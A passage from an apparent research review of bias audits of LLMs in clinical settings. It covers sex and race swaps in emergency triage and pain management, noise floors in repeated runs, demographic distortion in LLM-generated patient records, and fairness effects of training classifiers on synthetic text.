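Koo (2026), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, tested two LLMs on a larger sample, the discharge summaries of 8,000 patients. Each model predicted ten diagnoses for each patient's next visit. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly predicted 47.0% of the diagnoses that doctors later recorded for White patients, 50.4% for Black patients, 51.7% for Hispanic patients and 50.9% for Asian patients. GPT-4o mini did worse for every group, and its percentage was also lowest for White patients.

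This test found no evidence that the models performed worse for minority patients. However, the sample included 5,742 White patients and only 240 Asian patients, and the uncertainty range was about five times as wide for Asian patients. The test also uses doctors' recorded diagnoses as the correct answers, so it cannot show whether doctors overlook illnesses more often in one group.

Research on mental health gives bias less attention than the subject needs. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024. In 107 of them, the researchers discussed bias or clinical usefulness in relation to data collection, but in only 31 did they discuss either in relation to what happens after deployment. Most of the studies predicted depression, mainly from social media posts, so even a careful fairness test in this field would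 often be weak evidence about hospital notes.

### Swapping the patient's sex in emergency triage

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Many American hospitals use a scale from 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to 5, for those who can safely wait. Young and Matthews (2026) audited LLMs on this task in *EQUITRIAGE*. They turned real emergency records into short descriptions with the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medications, and an invented first name. They then made a second version of each description with the opposite sex and a new name typical of that sex and the patient's race. Five LLMs rated 9,346 of these pairs at temperature 0.

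| Model | Flip rate after the swap | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Flips against the woman for each flip against the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last column uses the swapped pairs and counts a flip against the woman when her version received the less urgent rating. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. This is worrying because hospitals already take longer to evaluate women with acute heart disease. Gemini 3 Flash also leaned against women, though less strongly. Nemotron 3 Super leaned slightly against men, and the other two models showed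 no clear direction.

The same DeepSeek model looked fair when judged by calibration. Among patients it rated equally urgent, the shares of women and men whose condition led to hospital admission, transfer or death differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This check compares different patients, and a bias that affects a few percent of them barely changes the group averages. A developer who checked only calibration would have missed that the model often rated the same chest pain as less urgent in a woman.

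The descriptions omit much of what a triage nurse sees, such as how the patient breathes and walks. Young and Matthews therefore say they tested how written cases are rated, not triage itself.

Researchers can also study triage by training a model on nurses' past decisions and then swapping the patient's sex. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) did this with a large set of French records and found a consistent difference between the sexes, which also appeared in American data. The model probably learned the difference from the recorded decisions, so the result reflects the records as much as the model. According to the paper, the method is not yet an audit of what happens at the bedside. Young and Matthews also cite research by Guerra-Adames and colleagues on more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which the same presentation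 received a less severe rating about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

Omar and colleagues tested many more traits in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Young and Matthews call it the largest audit of its kind, with nine LLMs, 1,000 emergency cases and 1.7 million outputs. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic. The researchers kept the medical facts the same and added one of 31 social or demographic labels. The models' advice on urgency of treatment, choice of scans and referral for mental health care differed systematically between labels.

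Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. This is reassuring about their comparisons of averages, but it doesn't show that individual patients received stable advice, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the advice for a single patient changes.

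### How often a model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues gave six models sixteen invented cases. In each case, the model set the urgency, ordered tests, received the results, decided on admission and intensive care, chose pain relief and wrote up the visit. The researchers repeated every case ten times with identical text (six times for one model) and compared all pairs of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The noise floor is the share of comparisons in which the decision differed.

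| Model | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 21.5% |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 23.7% |

Model size predicts the noise floor poorly, since the two smallest models of known size are at opposite ends of the table. The noise also varies with the type of decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different answers about intensive care in 2.2% of comparisons, but about whether to be cautious with controlled drugs in 17.9%. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so part of the noise may come from the vague question.

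A flip rate below the noise floor is not evidence of bias, because the model would have changed that many answers anyway. In a small pilot, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, altered 6 of 24 decisions. That looks alarming until one learns that an unchanged description altered 5 of 24. (The researchers had reworded one prompt partway through, which affected both counts.)

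A low flip rate is not evidence of fairness either. Let p be the probability that a model recommends intensive care for one version of a patient, and q the probability for the other version. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that one run of each disagree is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

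Because the group effect is squared, a difference of 10 percentage points in care adds only one point to the flip rate. It can even be accompanied by a flip rate below the noise floor of one version:

| | No group effect | Group effect of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care for the man | 60% | 60% |
| Intensive care for the woman | 60% | 70% |
| Noise floor measured on the man's version | 48% | 48% |
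| Expected flip rate | 48% | 46% |
| Pairs in which only the woman gets intensive care | 24% | 28% |
| Pairs in which only the man gets intensive care | 24% | 18% |

An auditor who looked only at the flip rate would find the unfair model slightly more stable than the fair one. The difference in fairness appears only in the last two rows. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction of the flips and reporting the noise floor separately for each decision and for both versions of the patient.

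Developers can reduce the noise. At temperature 0, three of the four models the researchers ran locally always repeated their decisions, but a model accessed through an online service still changed 2.3% of them. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise for Claude Haiku 4.5. But if a hospital runs its model with more randomness than the auditor did, the audit doesn't describe the system that patients encounter.

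The triage results should be read against the noise floor, or how often a model's rating changes on identical text. Young and Matthews attributed flip rates below 5% to chance and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They ran identical text twice for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose rating changed in 2 of 499 cases. Their test with name, age and sex removed gives a rough estimate of noise for the other four. Without those details, the two versions of a patient should be identical, so any flips must come from noise. This estimate is imperfect because a missing age may make a case harder to rate.

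Nemotron's flip rate of 43.8%, the highest in the audit, is almost useless as evidence about gender, because the model changed 63.5% of its ratings even when the versions were the same. Mistral's flips also look like noise. For Gemini 3 Flash, the drop from 11.7% to 0.5% is good evidence that the model responded to the patient's name or sex. DeepSeek V3.1's bias shows up only in the direction of its flips. Its flip rate was nearly the same with the sex swapped (12.0%) as without any identity (11.9%). But with the swap, the flips went against women more than twice as often as against men, while without identity they went in both directions equally often.

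*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. It added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the questions and compared the models' answers with their answers to the original versions. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). Some of those changes must be noise, and others may come from awkward text, since the opening could introduce a 45-year-old before a question about a newborn. Comparing the answers for a Black man with those for a White man would have isolated the effect of race better.

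### The pain-management audit

Clinicians in the United States give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than White patients, so it makes sense to test language models for inherited bias in pain management. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews found little sign of it. They measured the noise floor for every model and tested the direction of any difference as well as the number of changed answers.

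Their first study used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models read six cases, such as a broken thigh bone or a kidney stone, with the patient described as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and as a man or a woman. The models then rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The researchers compared each patient with a White man who had the same condition. In a trial version, the description included the patient's own pain rating, but the models mostly copied it, so the researchers removed it because a copied rating could not reveal bias.

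No difference in the main tests remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With Gemma 3, the decision about a strong opioid changed in 17.9% of repeated runs of the same text and in 19.3% of comparisons between a White man and another patient. But the estimates are imprecise because the study used only six cases, and for opioids it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

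The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician for Q-Pain, an earlier test of bias in pain treatment. It tested 17 models, some under more than one setting, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 24 configurations. Of 1,386 comparisons between patients, 25 were significant before correction for multiple comparisons and none were after. Every comparison of pain ratings showed equivalence within one point, and 237 of the 238 on Q-Pain cases showed it within a quarter of a point.

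A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all of which favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning turned on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. More opioids are not necessarily better care, so this difference does not clearly benefit the patients.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. In the Q-Pain cases, the models could offer a low or a high dose.

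| What changed | Pain rating | Share given the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's race and sex (largest difference) | 0.17 points | 10 points |
| Reasoning effort of gpt-oss 120B, low to high | up to 0.38 points | 16 to 19 points |
| Gemma 3, compressed local copy to fuller online copy | 0.02 points or less | 23 to 25 points |
| Model or configuration, for the same White man | 7.5 to 8.3 | 6% to 93% |

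The two copies of Gemma 3 also ran on different software, so compression may not have caused the difference between them. Still, a hospital that replaced one copy with the other could change every patient's treatment without changing any measure of fairness between groups.

Their result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, most differences in opioid offers were equivalent within 10 percentage points, but covering all of them took a margin of 16 points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have favoured him by offering more. The expert's answer in all 50 cases was to give the low dose, so the test cannot show whether a model wrongly gives opioids to one group when it should refuse them. Llama 3.2, one of the models in the first study, gave each case the same pain rating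 whoever the patient was. Its ratings were therefore equal across groups, but they depended on almost nothing except the diagnosis.

### Stated identity and names

Young and Matthews stated the patient's race in some descriptions and implied it through a name in others, because a model trained to be careful about race may respond cautiously to the word "Black" but not to the name Jamal Washington. They expected lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with Black or Hispanic names but did not find them.

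The audit found a slight difference between stating a patient's race and implying it through a name. Average pain ratings were higher for Black patients than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations when the description stated race, and in 12 when it used names. The typical difference in ratings was only two or three hundredths of a point. The higher count for stated race is consistent with models reacting to an explicit mention of race, but the audit did not test the cause.

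A single name can also mislead an auditor. In the first study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly above that of White men. The researchers had used two names for each group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. Ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were close to those for the other groups. If the audit had used only Greg Baker for White men, it might have reported a reaction to one name as a bias against the whole group.

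The triage audit found similar complications. Gemini 3 Flash changed 18.5% of its ratings when a name was replaced with another of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, but only 11.7% when both name and sex changed. The name test ran through a different online service, which may explain some of the gap. For DeepSeek V3.1, an audit that changed only names would have missed the bias against women. Changing only the name produced no clear lean against either sex, but changing only the stated sex produced 1.57 rating changes against the woman for each one against the man, and changing both produced 2.15.

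Real notes contain other clues about a patient's background, including their address, housing, insurance and way of speaking. Young and Matthews cite a triage study by Jarrett and colleagues in which LLMs changed some patients' priority in harmful ways because of their psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use, but not because of their race, language or insurance. They also cite evidence that a single stigmatizing sentence can make a model recommend less aggressive treatment. Clinicians write words of doubt more often about Black patients, so these words could act as a proxy for race, much like prior cases in court records. Swapping the race or name in a note would leave these words in both versions.

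### Why the audits disagree

Newer models may be fairer. The original Q-Pain study found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently, while the 2026 audit found no reliable disadvantage for minority patients. Because both used the same set of cases, this is better evidence of progress than a comparison between unrelated tests, though the answer format and the statistics also changed. Young and Matthews suggest that later training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers removed the most direct form of the bias.

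Model progress cannot explain all of the results, however, because Gemini 3 Flash showed bias against women in triage, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable difference by sex in the pain audit. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. In triage, a model must choose one of five urgency levels, so a slight change in its judgment can move a borderline patient to another level. The strongest triage bias also concerned chest pain, which was not among the pain audit's six cases. A model may have learned from medical writing to associate heart attacks with men without learning to assume that women feel less pain from a broken leg.

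The audits also differ in the size of the effects they could detect. DeepSeek V3.1 put women at a net disadvantage in about 4.4% of triage pairs, which was easy to detect with 9,346 pairs. In the pain audit, the researchers treated differences in opioid offers of up to 10 percentage points as equivalent, so the opioid result does not rule out a bias as large as the one in triage. The pain ratings were measured much more precisely, and they do provide evidence that there was no meaningful difference.

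Correcting for multiple tests can also change which differences count as significant. If the researchers in the pain study had compared only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's ratings for Black and White men, they would have reported higher pain ratings for Black men. After correction for all 1,386 comparisons, the difference was no longer significant. Both statements would be accurate, so an auditor should choose the comparisons in advance. The triage researchers did this for most of their hypotheses, while the pain study was exploratory.

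The models tested limit how far either result applies to current systems. The proprietary models in the pain audit were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all smaller versions from earlier generations. The newest model in that audit was Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026, which rated the pain of Black women slightly higher than that of White men. None of these audits covers the largest proprietary models of late 2026. Running each triage pair several times on those models and on the models from the pain audit would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model's age.

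## Whether classifiers inherit bias from synthetic data

The audits of triage and pain management tested LLMs whose answers a clinician might act on directly. An LLM can also affect patients indirectly, by writing a classifier's training examples. The classifier inherits a bias this way only if the LLM writes distorted text and the classifier learns the distortion and applies it to real people. The evidence that LLMs write distorted text is much stronger than the evidence about how that text affects classifiers.

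### The patients that generators invent

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven open models write patient records for 20 diseases. The models belong to the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families and are now several generations old. Each model answered ten prompts per disease, 100 times per prompt, producing 140,000 records in total. The prompts named the disease but left the patient's sex and race to the model.

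The researchers measured bias with a statistical parity difference (SPD). Their two proportions are a group's share of the generated records and its share of real US patients with the disease:

SPD = generated share − real share

Qwen-14B made 97.3% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, while women are 75.8% of real patients, so the difference for women is +21.5 percentage points. Llama 2-13B made 95.7% of its hypertension patients men. The real share is 52.2%, a difference of +43.5 points. The largest model in each family produced these shares of women:

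| Disease | Real patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2-13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% | 77.7% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Major depression | 63.3% | 98.5% | 84.8% | 44.3% |
| Hypertension | 47.8% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| COVID-19 | 45.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Colon cancer | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Except in Yi-34B's records for multiple sclerosis and depression, the models made nearly every patient the sex that is more common among real patients. This is probably because each request was for a single patient. If 52% of real hypertension patients are men and the model nearly always writes the more probable patient, men could make up 96% of the synthetic records. Developers can avoid this distortion by stating the sex in the prompt and requesting the right number of each. They would still have to check whether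 the notes describe men and women differently.

Huang and colleagues did not train a classifier on the records. Based on their figures, though, a classifier trained on 1,000 of Llama 2-13B's records for hypertension and 1,000 for rheumatoid arthritis could learn a crude rule that ignores the symptoms and assigns every man to hypertension and every woman to arthritis.

| Correct answers from the crude rule | Hypertension | Arthritis | Overall |
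|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | 95.7% | 99.2% | 97% |
| Real patients, equal numbers of each disease | 52.2% | 74.1% | 63% |

On real patients, the rule misses every woman with hypertension. A trained classifier would also use the symptoms, but training on the synthetic records would strongly favor relying on sex.

Race varied more from model to model. Yi-34B made 77.2% of its hypertension patients Black, compared with a real share of 14.7%, while the smaller Yi-6B made 1.1% of them Black. Averaged over all diseases, Yi-34B overrepresented Black patients by 14.9 points and Yi-6B underrepresented them by 17.0. The average difference over all seven models was only +1.1 points because the errors cancel. Every model underrepresented Hispanic patients, by about 12 points on average.

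Incomplete records can also hide a distortion, because they still count toward the total. Men made up 78.9% of Llama 2-13B's HIV records, only 2.2 points below their 81.1% share of real patients. But 20.8% of the records gave no sex, and 0.3% described women. Among the records that stated a sex, 99.6% described men.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models write more complete but more biased records. However, the trend in gender bias was not statistically significant, and the smallest model is hard to compare with the others because more than a third of its records lacked the patient's sex or race. The study covered only three families of models, so its result is a weak basis for predicting how today's much larger generators behave.

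### Copying the examples in a prompt

Developers often give a generator some real records to imitate. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a skew in such examples carries over to the output, using four open models and tables of personal data instead of text.

When they increased the share of Black people among the examples, the share in the generated rows rose roughly in proportion. They describe the output as a mixture of what the model would write without examples and what the examples contain. In simplified form:

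generated share ≈ (1 − α) × default share + α × share in the examples

α is the influence of the examples, from 0 to 1. Suppose 10% of the people a model describes are Black by default, and 60% of the people in the examples are Black. The generated share is then 35% if α is 0.5 and 55% if α is 0.9. The researchers did not estimate α, but in all four models the examples had more influence as their number rose from 20 to 80.

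The models also copied links between a group and an outcome. Recasens and colleagues raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at 50% among the men. The share then rose among the generated women too, and stayed close to 50% among the generated men. The prompt told the model to write equal numbers of women and men, but such an instruction only corrects how often each group appears, not the outcomes associated with it in the data.

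Some links are invisible to a reviewer who checks one characteristic at a time. In another experiment, the researchers made high incomes more common among Black women and White men, and less common among White women and Black men. The generated rows reproduced this pattern too. With four groups of equal size, the shares of high earners might look like this:

| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
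| Women | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Men | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Comparing women with men, or Black people with White people, would reveal no difference at all.

When Recasens and colleagues trained classifiers on data generated from skewed examples, the effect on predictions about real people varied with the generator, the dataset and the type of classifier. If clinical text behaves like the tabular data in these experiments, a hospital that gives a generator 80 of its own discharge notes as examples should expect the synthetic notes to reproduce the associations in them. Adding more examples would make the synthetic notes match the hospital's records more closely, including their faults.

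### Training a model on its own text

Li and colleagues tested whether distortions of this kind reach a trained model. They had Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write synthetic text, then trained it further on a mixture of that text and real text. For the gender experiments, the real text was online biographies of people in six professions, half of them men and half women. The synthetic text was also biographies, which the model wrote in response to six types of prompt.

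| Type of prompt | Example of what it requests |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | The biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | The biography of a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | The biography of a person named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are professors at one university: the biography of the outstanding one |
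| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same choice, with each person's age, sex and culture stated |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same choice between two people known only by name |

A contextual prompt describes one person, and a contrastive prompt makes the model choose between two. "Single" prompts mention one characteristic, and "intersectional" prompts combine several. The implicit prompts have no "single" version because a name usually hints at both sex and culture. A seventh, neutral prompt specified only the occupation of the biography's subject, such as professor.

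Li and colleagues call all of this text biased, but their six types are ways of phrasing a request, which can be harmless. For example, a developer might ask for the biography of a female professor to balance a dataset. The experiments therefore apply to ordinary augmentation as much as to deliberately slanted text.

The synthetic share of the training data was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The total stayed at 3,600 biographies, so the 50% set had only half as many real ones as the 0% set. Some of the harm at 50% may come from the smaller amount of real data rather than from social bias.

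### Effects on accuracy, pay and hiring

After training, the model had to name the profession in 900 biographies of men and 900 of women. Li and colleagues report that synthetic text raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women at every share, and they describe this as a wider gap. But the gap appears to narrow in their charts, because the model was more accurate for women throughout, at about 84.5% to 87%, compared with about 80% to 82% for men. For example, if accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.5% for men and fell from 86.5% to 85% for women, the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3.5.

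The classifier still performed worse for women than before. An auditor who looked only at the gap between groups would have recorded an improvement, which is another reason to report each group's score. The changes were statistically significant in the researchers' tests but small, since one percentage point is nine biographies.

The most damaging prompts included those that stated the sex of two people and made the model choose between them, and those that gave only a name. As published, the name prompt doesn't mention a profession, so some of the resulting biographies may have fitted their labels poorly, which would lower accuracy even if the text contained no stereotypes.

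The evidence of growing inequality is clearer for salaries. The model recommended a salary for each person in 60 biographies per profession, half of them about women. Training on synthetic text raised the recommendations for both sexes, but more for men, with every type of prompt except the contrastive implicit one. The men and women in the biographies had different careers, so a gap between their recommended salaries does not prove bias on its own, but the widening of that gap after training is stronger evidence.

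For hiring, the model chose one of eight equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman with names from each of four cultures. It favored candidates with Spanish names, especially men, and disfavored candidates with Arabic names. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in this task. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, where the models also chose the patients' sex and race themselves.

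Other models did not all move in the same direction.

| Model trained on its own text | Recommended salaries | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Rose for both sexes, more for men | Spanish names gained, Arabic names lost |
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 8B) | Rose more for men | Women chosen less often |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B, distilled) | Rose more for women | Women chosen more often |
| GPT-4o mini | Fell for men, rose for women | Women chosen more often |

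The test of GPT-4o mini was much larger, with 89,600 biographies from seven professions. The researchers replaced half of them with synthetic ones. The model already chose women in roughly three quarters of cases or more, and training on its own text raised that share. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training to make the model fair had made it favour women. In hiring, the synthetic text seems to have strengthened a preference the model already had, which a developer checking only for harm to women or minorities would have missed.

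In the Qwen family, the salary gap generally widened as the models grew, although more slowly at the larger sizes.

### Detecting hate speech and insults

In the experiments on culture, the real data were answers to international opinion surveys, and the synthetic data were the model's own answers when prompted to answer as, for example, a person influenced by Arabic culture. Li and colleagues then tested the model on 16,980 texts from four cultures, mostly social media posts and comments.

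Making 10% or 20% of the training data synthetic generally helped with tasks such as detecting spam or offensive language. But performance fell even at small shares, and kept falling as the share grew, on tasks more closely connected to social bias, such as recognising misogyny, homophobia or insults. The differences were only a few points of macro-F1, but they give developers reason to be careful about treating one proportion of synthetic data as "safe" for every task.

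The model also wrote stories about characters with names from the four cultures. Stories about characters with Arabic names contained more negative adjectives when 20% or 50% of the training data was synthetic, while stories about characters with Spanish names contained fewer at every synthetic share. This may matter to a hospital or court that uses the retrained model to generate the next dataset.

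### Repeated rounds

Li and colleagues repeated the cycle of writing and training five times to see whether the effects build up. Each round used a fresh sample of 3,600 real biographies, and text from the neutral prompt made up half of the training data.

The salary gap widened by a few thousand dollars over the five rounds, as recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. The model chose candidates with Arabic names less and less often. Accuracy at naming professions fell for both sexes, so men did not keep their initial gain. Adding fresh real data in every round did not prevent the drift, at least when half of the training data was synthetic.

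A hospital that retrains a classifier every year would not necessarily see the same pattern. In these experiments, the same model generated the data and was trained on it, so its preferences could feed back into its own training. Training a small classifier on a separate LLM's output does not change that LLM. The feedback could recur if the hospital also updates the generator with text from earlier rounds.

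### Three explanations

To look for the causes in the synthetic data, Li and colleagues first compared the model's answers to the survey questions with people's answers. The two often differed, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish culture. Training a classifier on the model's answers therefore teaches it the model's portrayal of a culture.

They also counted the men and women in the neutral biographies. Llama had written more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer but not architect. The researchers take this imbalance as a sign of unbalanced pre-training data, and they blame the dominance of men in that data for the falling accuracy on women. The count makes this explanation less convincing, because if numbers mattered, the extra biographies of women should have helped the classifier with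 women. The problem was more probably the content of the biographies. They may, for instance, have described female professors in such similar terms that the classifier learned little about real ones.

The last comparison used embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text internally. Real and synthetic texts mostly formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped only for survey answers where the prompt described a single person openly. In those cases, both datasets used the same question and only the answers differed.

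These three findings are plausible causes, but the researchers did not isolate any of them. For example, they could have corrected the number of women without changing the style of the text, and then trained again.

### Three attempts to prevent inheritance

Each explanation suggested a remedy. The token-based method puts a warning before every synthetic text that it may contain bias. The mask-based method replaces names and cultural labels with a placeholder, and "he" and "she" with "they". The loss-based method adds a penalty during training when the average embedding of the synthetic texts differs from that of the real ones:

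penalty = (average of real texts − average of synthetic texts)²

Matching the averages does not guarantee that the texts are alike. Suppose half of the real biographies have a value of 0 on some dimension and half have a value of 10, while every synthetic one has a value of 5. The penalty is zero, although no synthetic biography resembles a real one on that dimension. The formula also averages over everyone, so a mismatch for women could offset a mismatch for men.

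| Task | Most effective method | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Naming professions | Warning | Could backfire when 5% of the data were explicit comparisons of a man and a woman |
| Salaries and hiring | Penalty | With half the data synthetic, some prompt types still gave worse results than real data alone |
| Recognising bias and insults | Varied with the type of prompt | No method did much when the prompt only named a culture |
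| Writing stories | None worked consistently | Gains were limited to particular prompts |

All three methods recovered some of the lost accuracy on women's biographies. Masking recovered the least, perhaps because it removes useful context and leaves subtler patterns in place. For GPT-4o mini, which had disadvantaged men, masking raised men's salaries and their share of hiring choices, but a gap between the sexes remained.

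Li and colleagues conclude that changes to training are not enough to address the subtler biases and that developers must also take care when they generate the data. Their results support this. It is also hard to recommend any of the three methods in advance, because a method that helped with one task or type of prompt could fail with another. A developer would have to test each combination of method, task and prompt type, and should also test using less synthetic text.

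### Rewording real notes

The results are more reassuring when an LLM only rewords real text. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to rewrite notes from the MIMIC hospital records, then trained classifiers on either the original or the rewritten notes to predict deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days.

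Neither of two fairness measures changed significantly when the rewritten notes replaced the originals. The first averages the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. The second, statistical parity difference, compares the share of each group that the classifier labels as likely to die, or to return.

However, the groups were broad. The researchers compared patients under and over 50, women and men, and white and non-white patients, and then averaged the three gaps. Averaging can hide changes in the individual gaps. If the gap is 4 points for sex, 10 for age and 4 for ethnicity, the average is 6. If rewording raises the sex gap to 8 and cuts the age gap to 6, the average is still 6. The "non-white" category can also hide differences, since errors could rise for Black patients while falling for Asian patients.

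The test also used rewritten notes for both training and evaluation. The researchers chose this design to keep differences in writing style from affecting the comparison. But a hospital that trained a classifier on rewritten notes would normally run it on real ones, which are full of abbreviations and fragments. If one group of patients comes mainly through the emergency department, where staff write in a hurry, a classifier trained on tidy prose might make more mistakes about that group, and a test on tidy prose would not show it.

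Rewording also lost information. In a small sample that the researchers checked fact by fact, Llama's versions kept 59% of the facts in the original notes, and only 31% when the note was longer than 2,000 words. Mistral's versions kept 81%, and 72% for the longer notes. Predictions of death and readmission hardly suffered, since they depend on a patient's general condition, but F1 scores for assigning diagnosis codes were 4% to 10% lower. The fairness test covered only deaths and readmissions, so it left out diagnosis coding, where the missing details mattered most. Patients with several illnesses probably have the longest notes. If so, their notes would lose the most detail.

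When the model reworded a note in pieces of about 150 words, it kept more of the facts but also added more unsupported claims, because it processed each piece without the rest of the note.

In a further experiment, the researchers added rewritten notes to the real training data for diagnosis codes and tested the classifier on real notes. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.21. For 391 codes that occurred only ten times each, F1 over all decisions rose from 0.04 to 0.10. This setup is closer to how a hospital would use synthetic data, but the results are not broken down by patient group. The gains could improve fairness, because Jones and colleagues found that a classifier did worst for patients whose illnesses were unusual in the data, and better recognition of rare codes might help those patients most. Running the fairness measures on this experiment would test the idea with little extra work.

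### Synthetic sentences about patients' lives

An earlier project came closer to a working medical classifier. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to find sentences in cancer patients' notes about six aspects of their lives: work, housing, transport, young children, relationships and social support. Only 3% of the 29,869 training sentences mentioned any of the six, and 20 mentioned a housing problem.

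The researchers had GPT-3.5 write extra sentences to fill the gaps and added 1,800 of them without human checking. They tested BERT and four sizes of Flan-T5, a family of open language models, on real notes. One task was to find any mention of the six topics, and the other was to find only those that might signal a need for help, such as mentions of unemployment.

| Macro-F1 on real notes | Any mention, without and with synthetic sentences | Possible need for help, without and with synthetic sentences |
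|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| Flan-T5 base | 0.36 → 0.49 | 0.24 → 0.35 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 → 0.60 | 0.27 → 0.49 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

The same synthetic sentences improved most versions of Flan-T5 but made BERT worse. The gains were largest for rare topics that a model had hardly recognised before, but the scores for those topics are uncertain because the test set contained only four sentences about housing and six about transport. Adding the synthetic sentences made the best models slightly worse on notes from another hospital.

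To test for bias, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 insert a race and a sex into synthetic sentences, so that "widower" might become "Hispanic widower", and checked by hand that the results made sense. None of the six topics depends on race or sex, so the labels should have stayed the same.

| Labels that changed after the insertion | Best fine-tuned model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention (419 pairs) | 14.3% | 21.5% |
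| Possible need for help (253 pairs) | 9.9% | 18.2% |

The fine-tuned models were more stable than ChatGPT, but these figures don't show whether the synthetic sentences made them more or less biased, because the main results don't compare the same model with and without synthetic data. Of the best models for the two tasks, only the first was trained on synthetic sentences. The two models also differed in size and task, so the gap between 14.3% and 9.9% has several possible explanations.

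This test, like the one on medical exam questions, compares a text that mentions no group with one that does, so some labels may have changed only because the sentence became longer or more awkward. Within each model, the only significant difference between groups was that ChatGPT changed its label more often when the inserted sex was female. The test used few pairs, so it could have missed weaker differences.

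The missing comparison would be easy to make because the researchers have published their sentence pairs. Anyone could train Flan-T5 XXL twice, with and without the 1,800 synthetic sentences, and run both versions on those pairs. If the labels changed more often in the version trained on synthetic data, and more often for some groups than for others, that would be direct evidence that a medical classifier had inherited bias.

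### Legal text

There is even less evidence about legal text. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) presents a system that checks answers to questions about contracts. An LLM splits each answer into separate statements, labels them correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds important points that are missing. Large models are expensive to run, so the researchers looked for cheaper alternatives. A jury of several fine-tuned models performed best, but fine-tuning with augmented data best balanced performance and cost.

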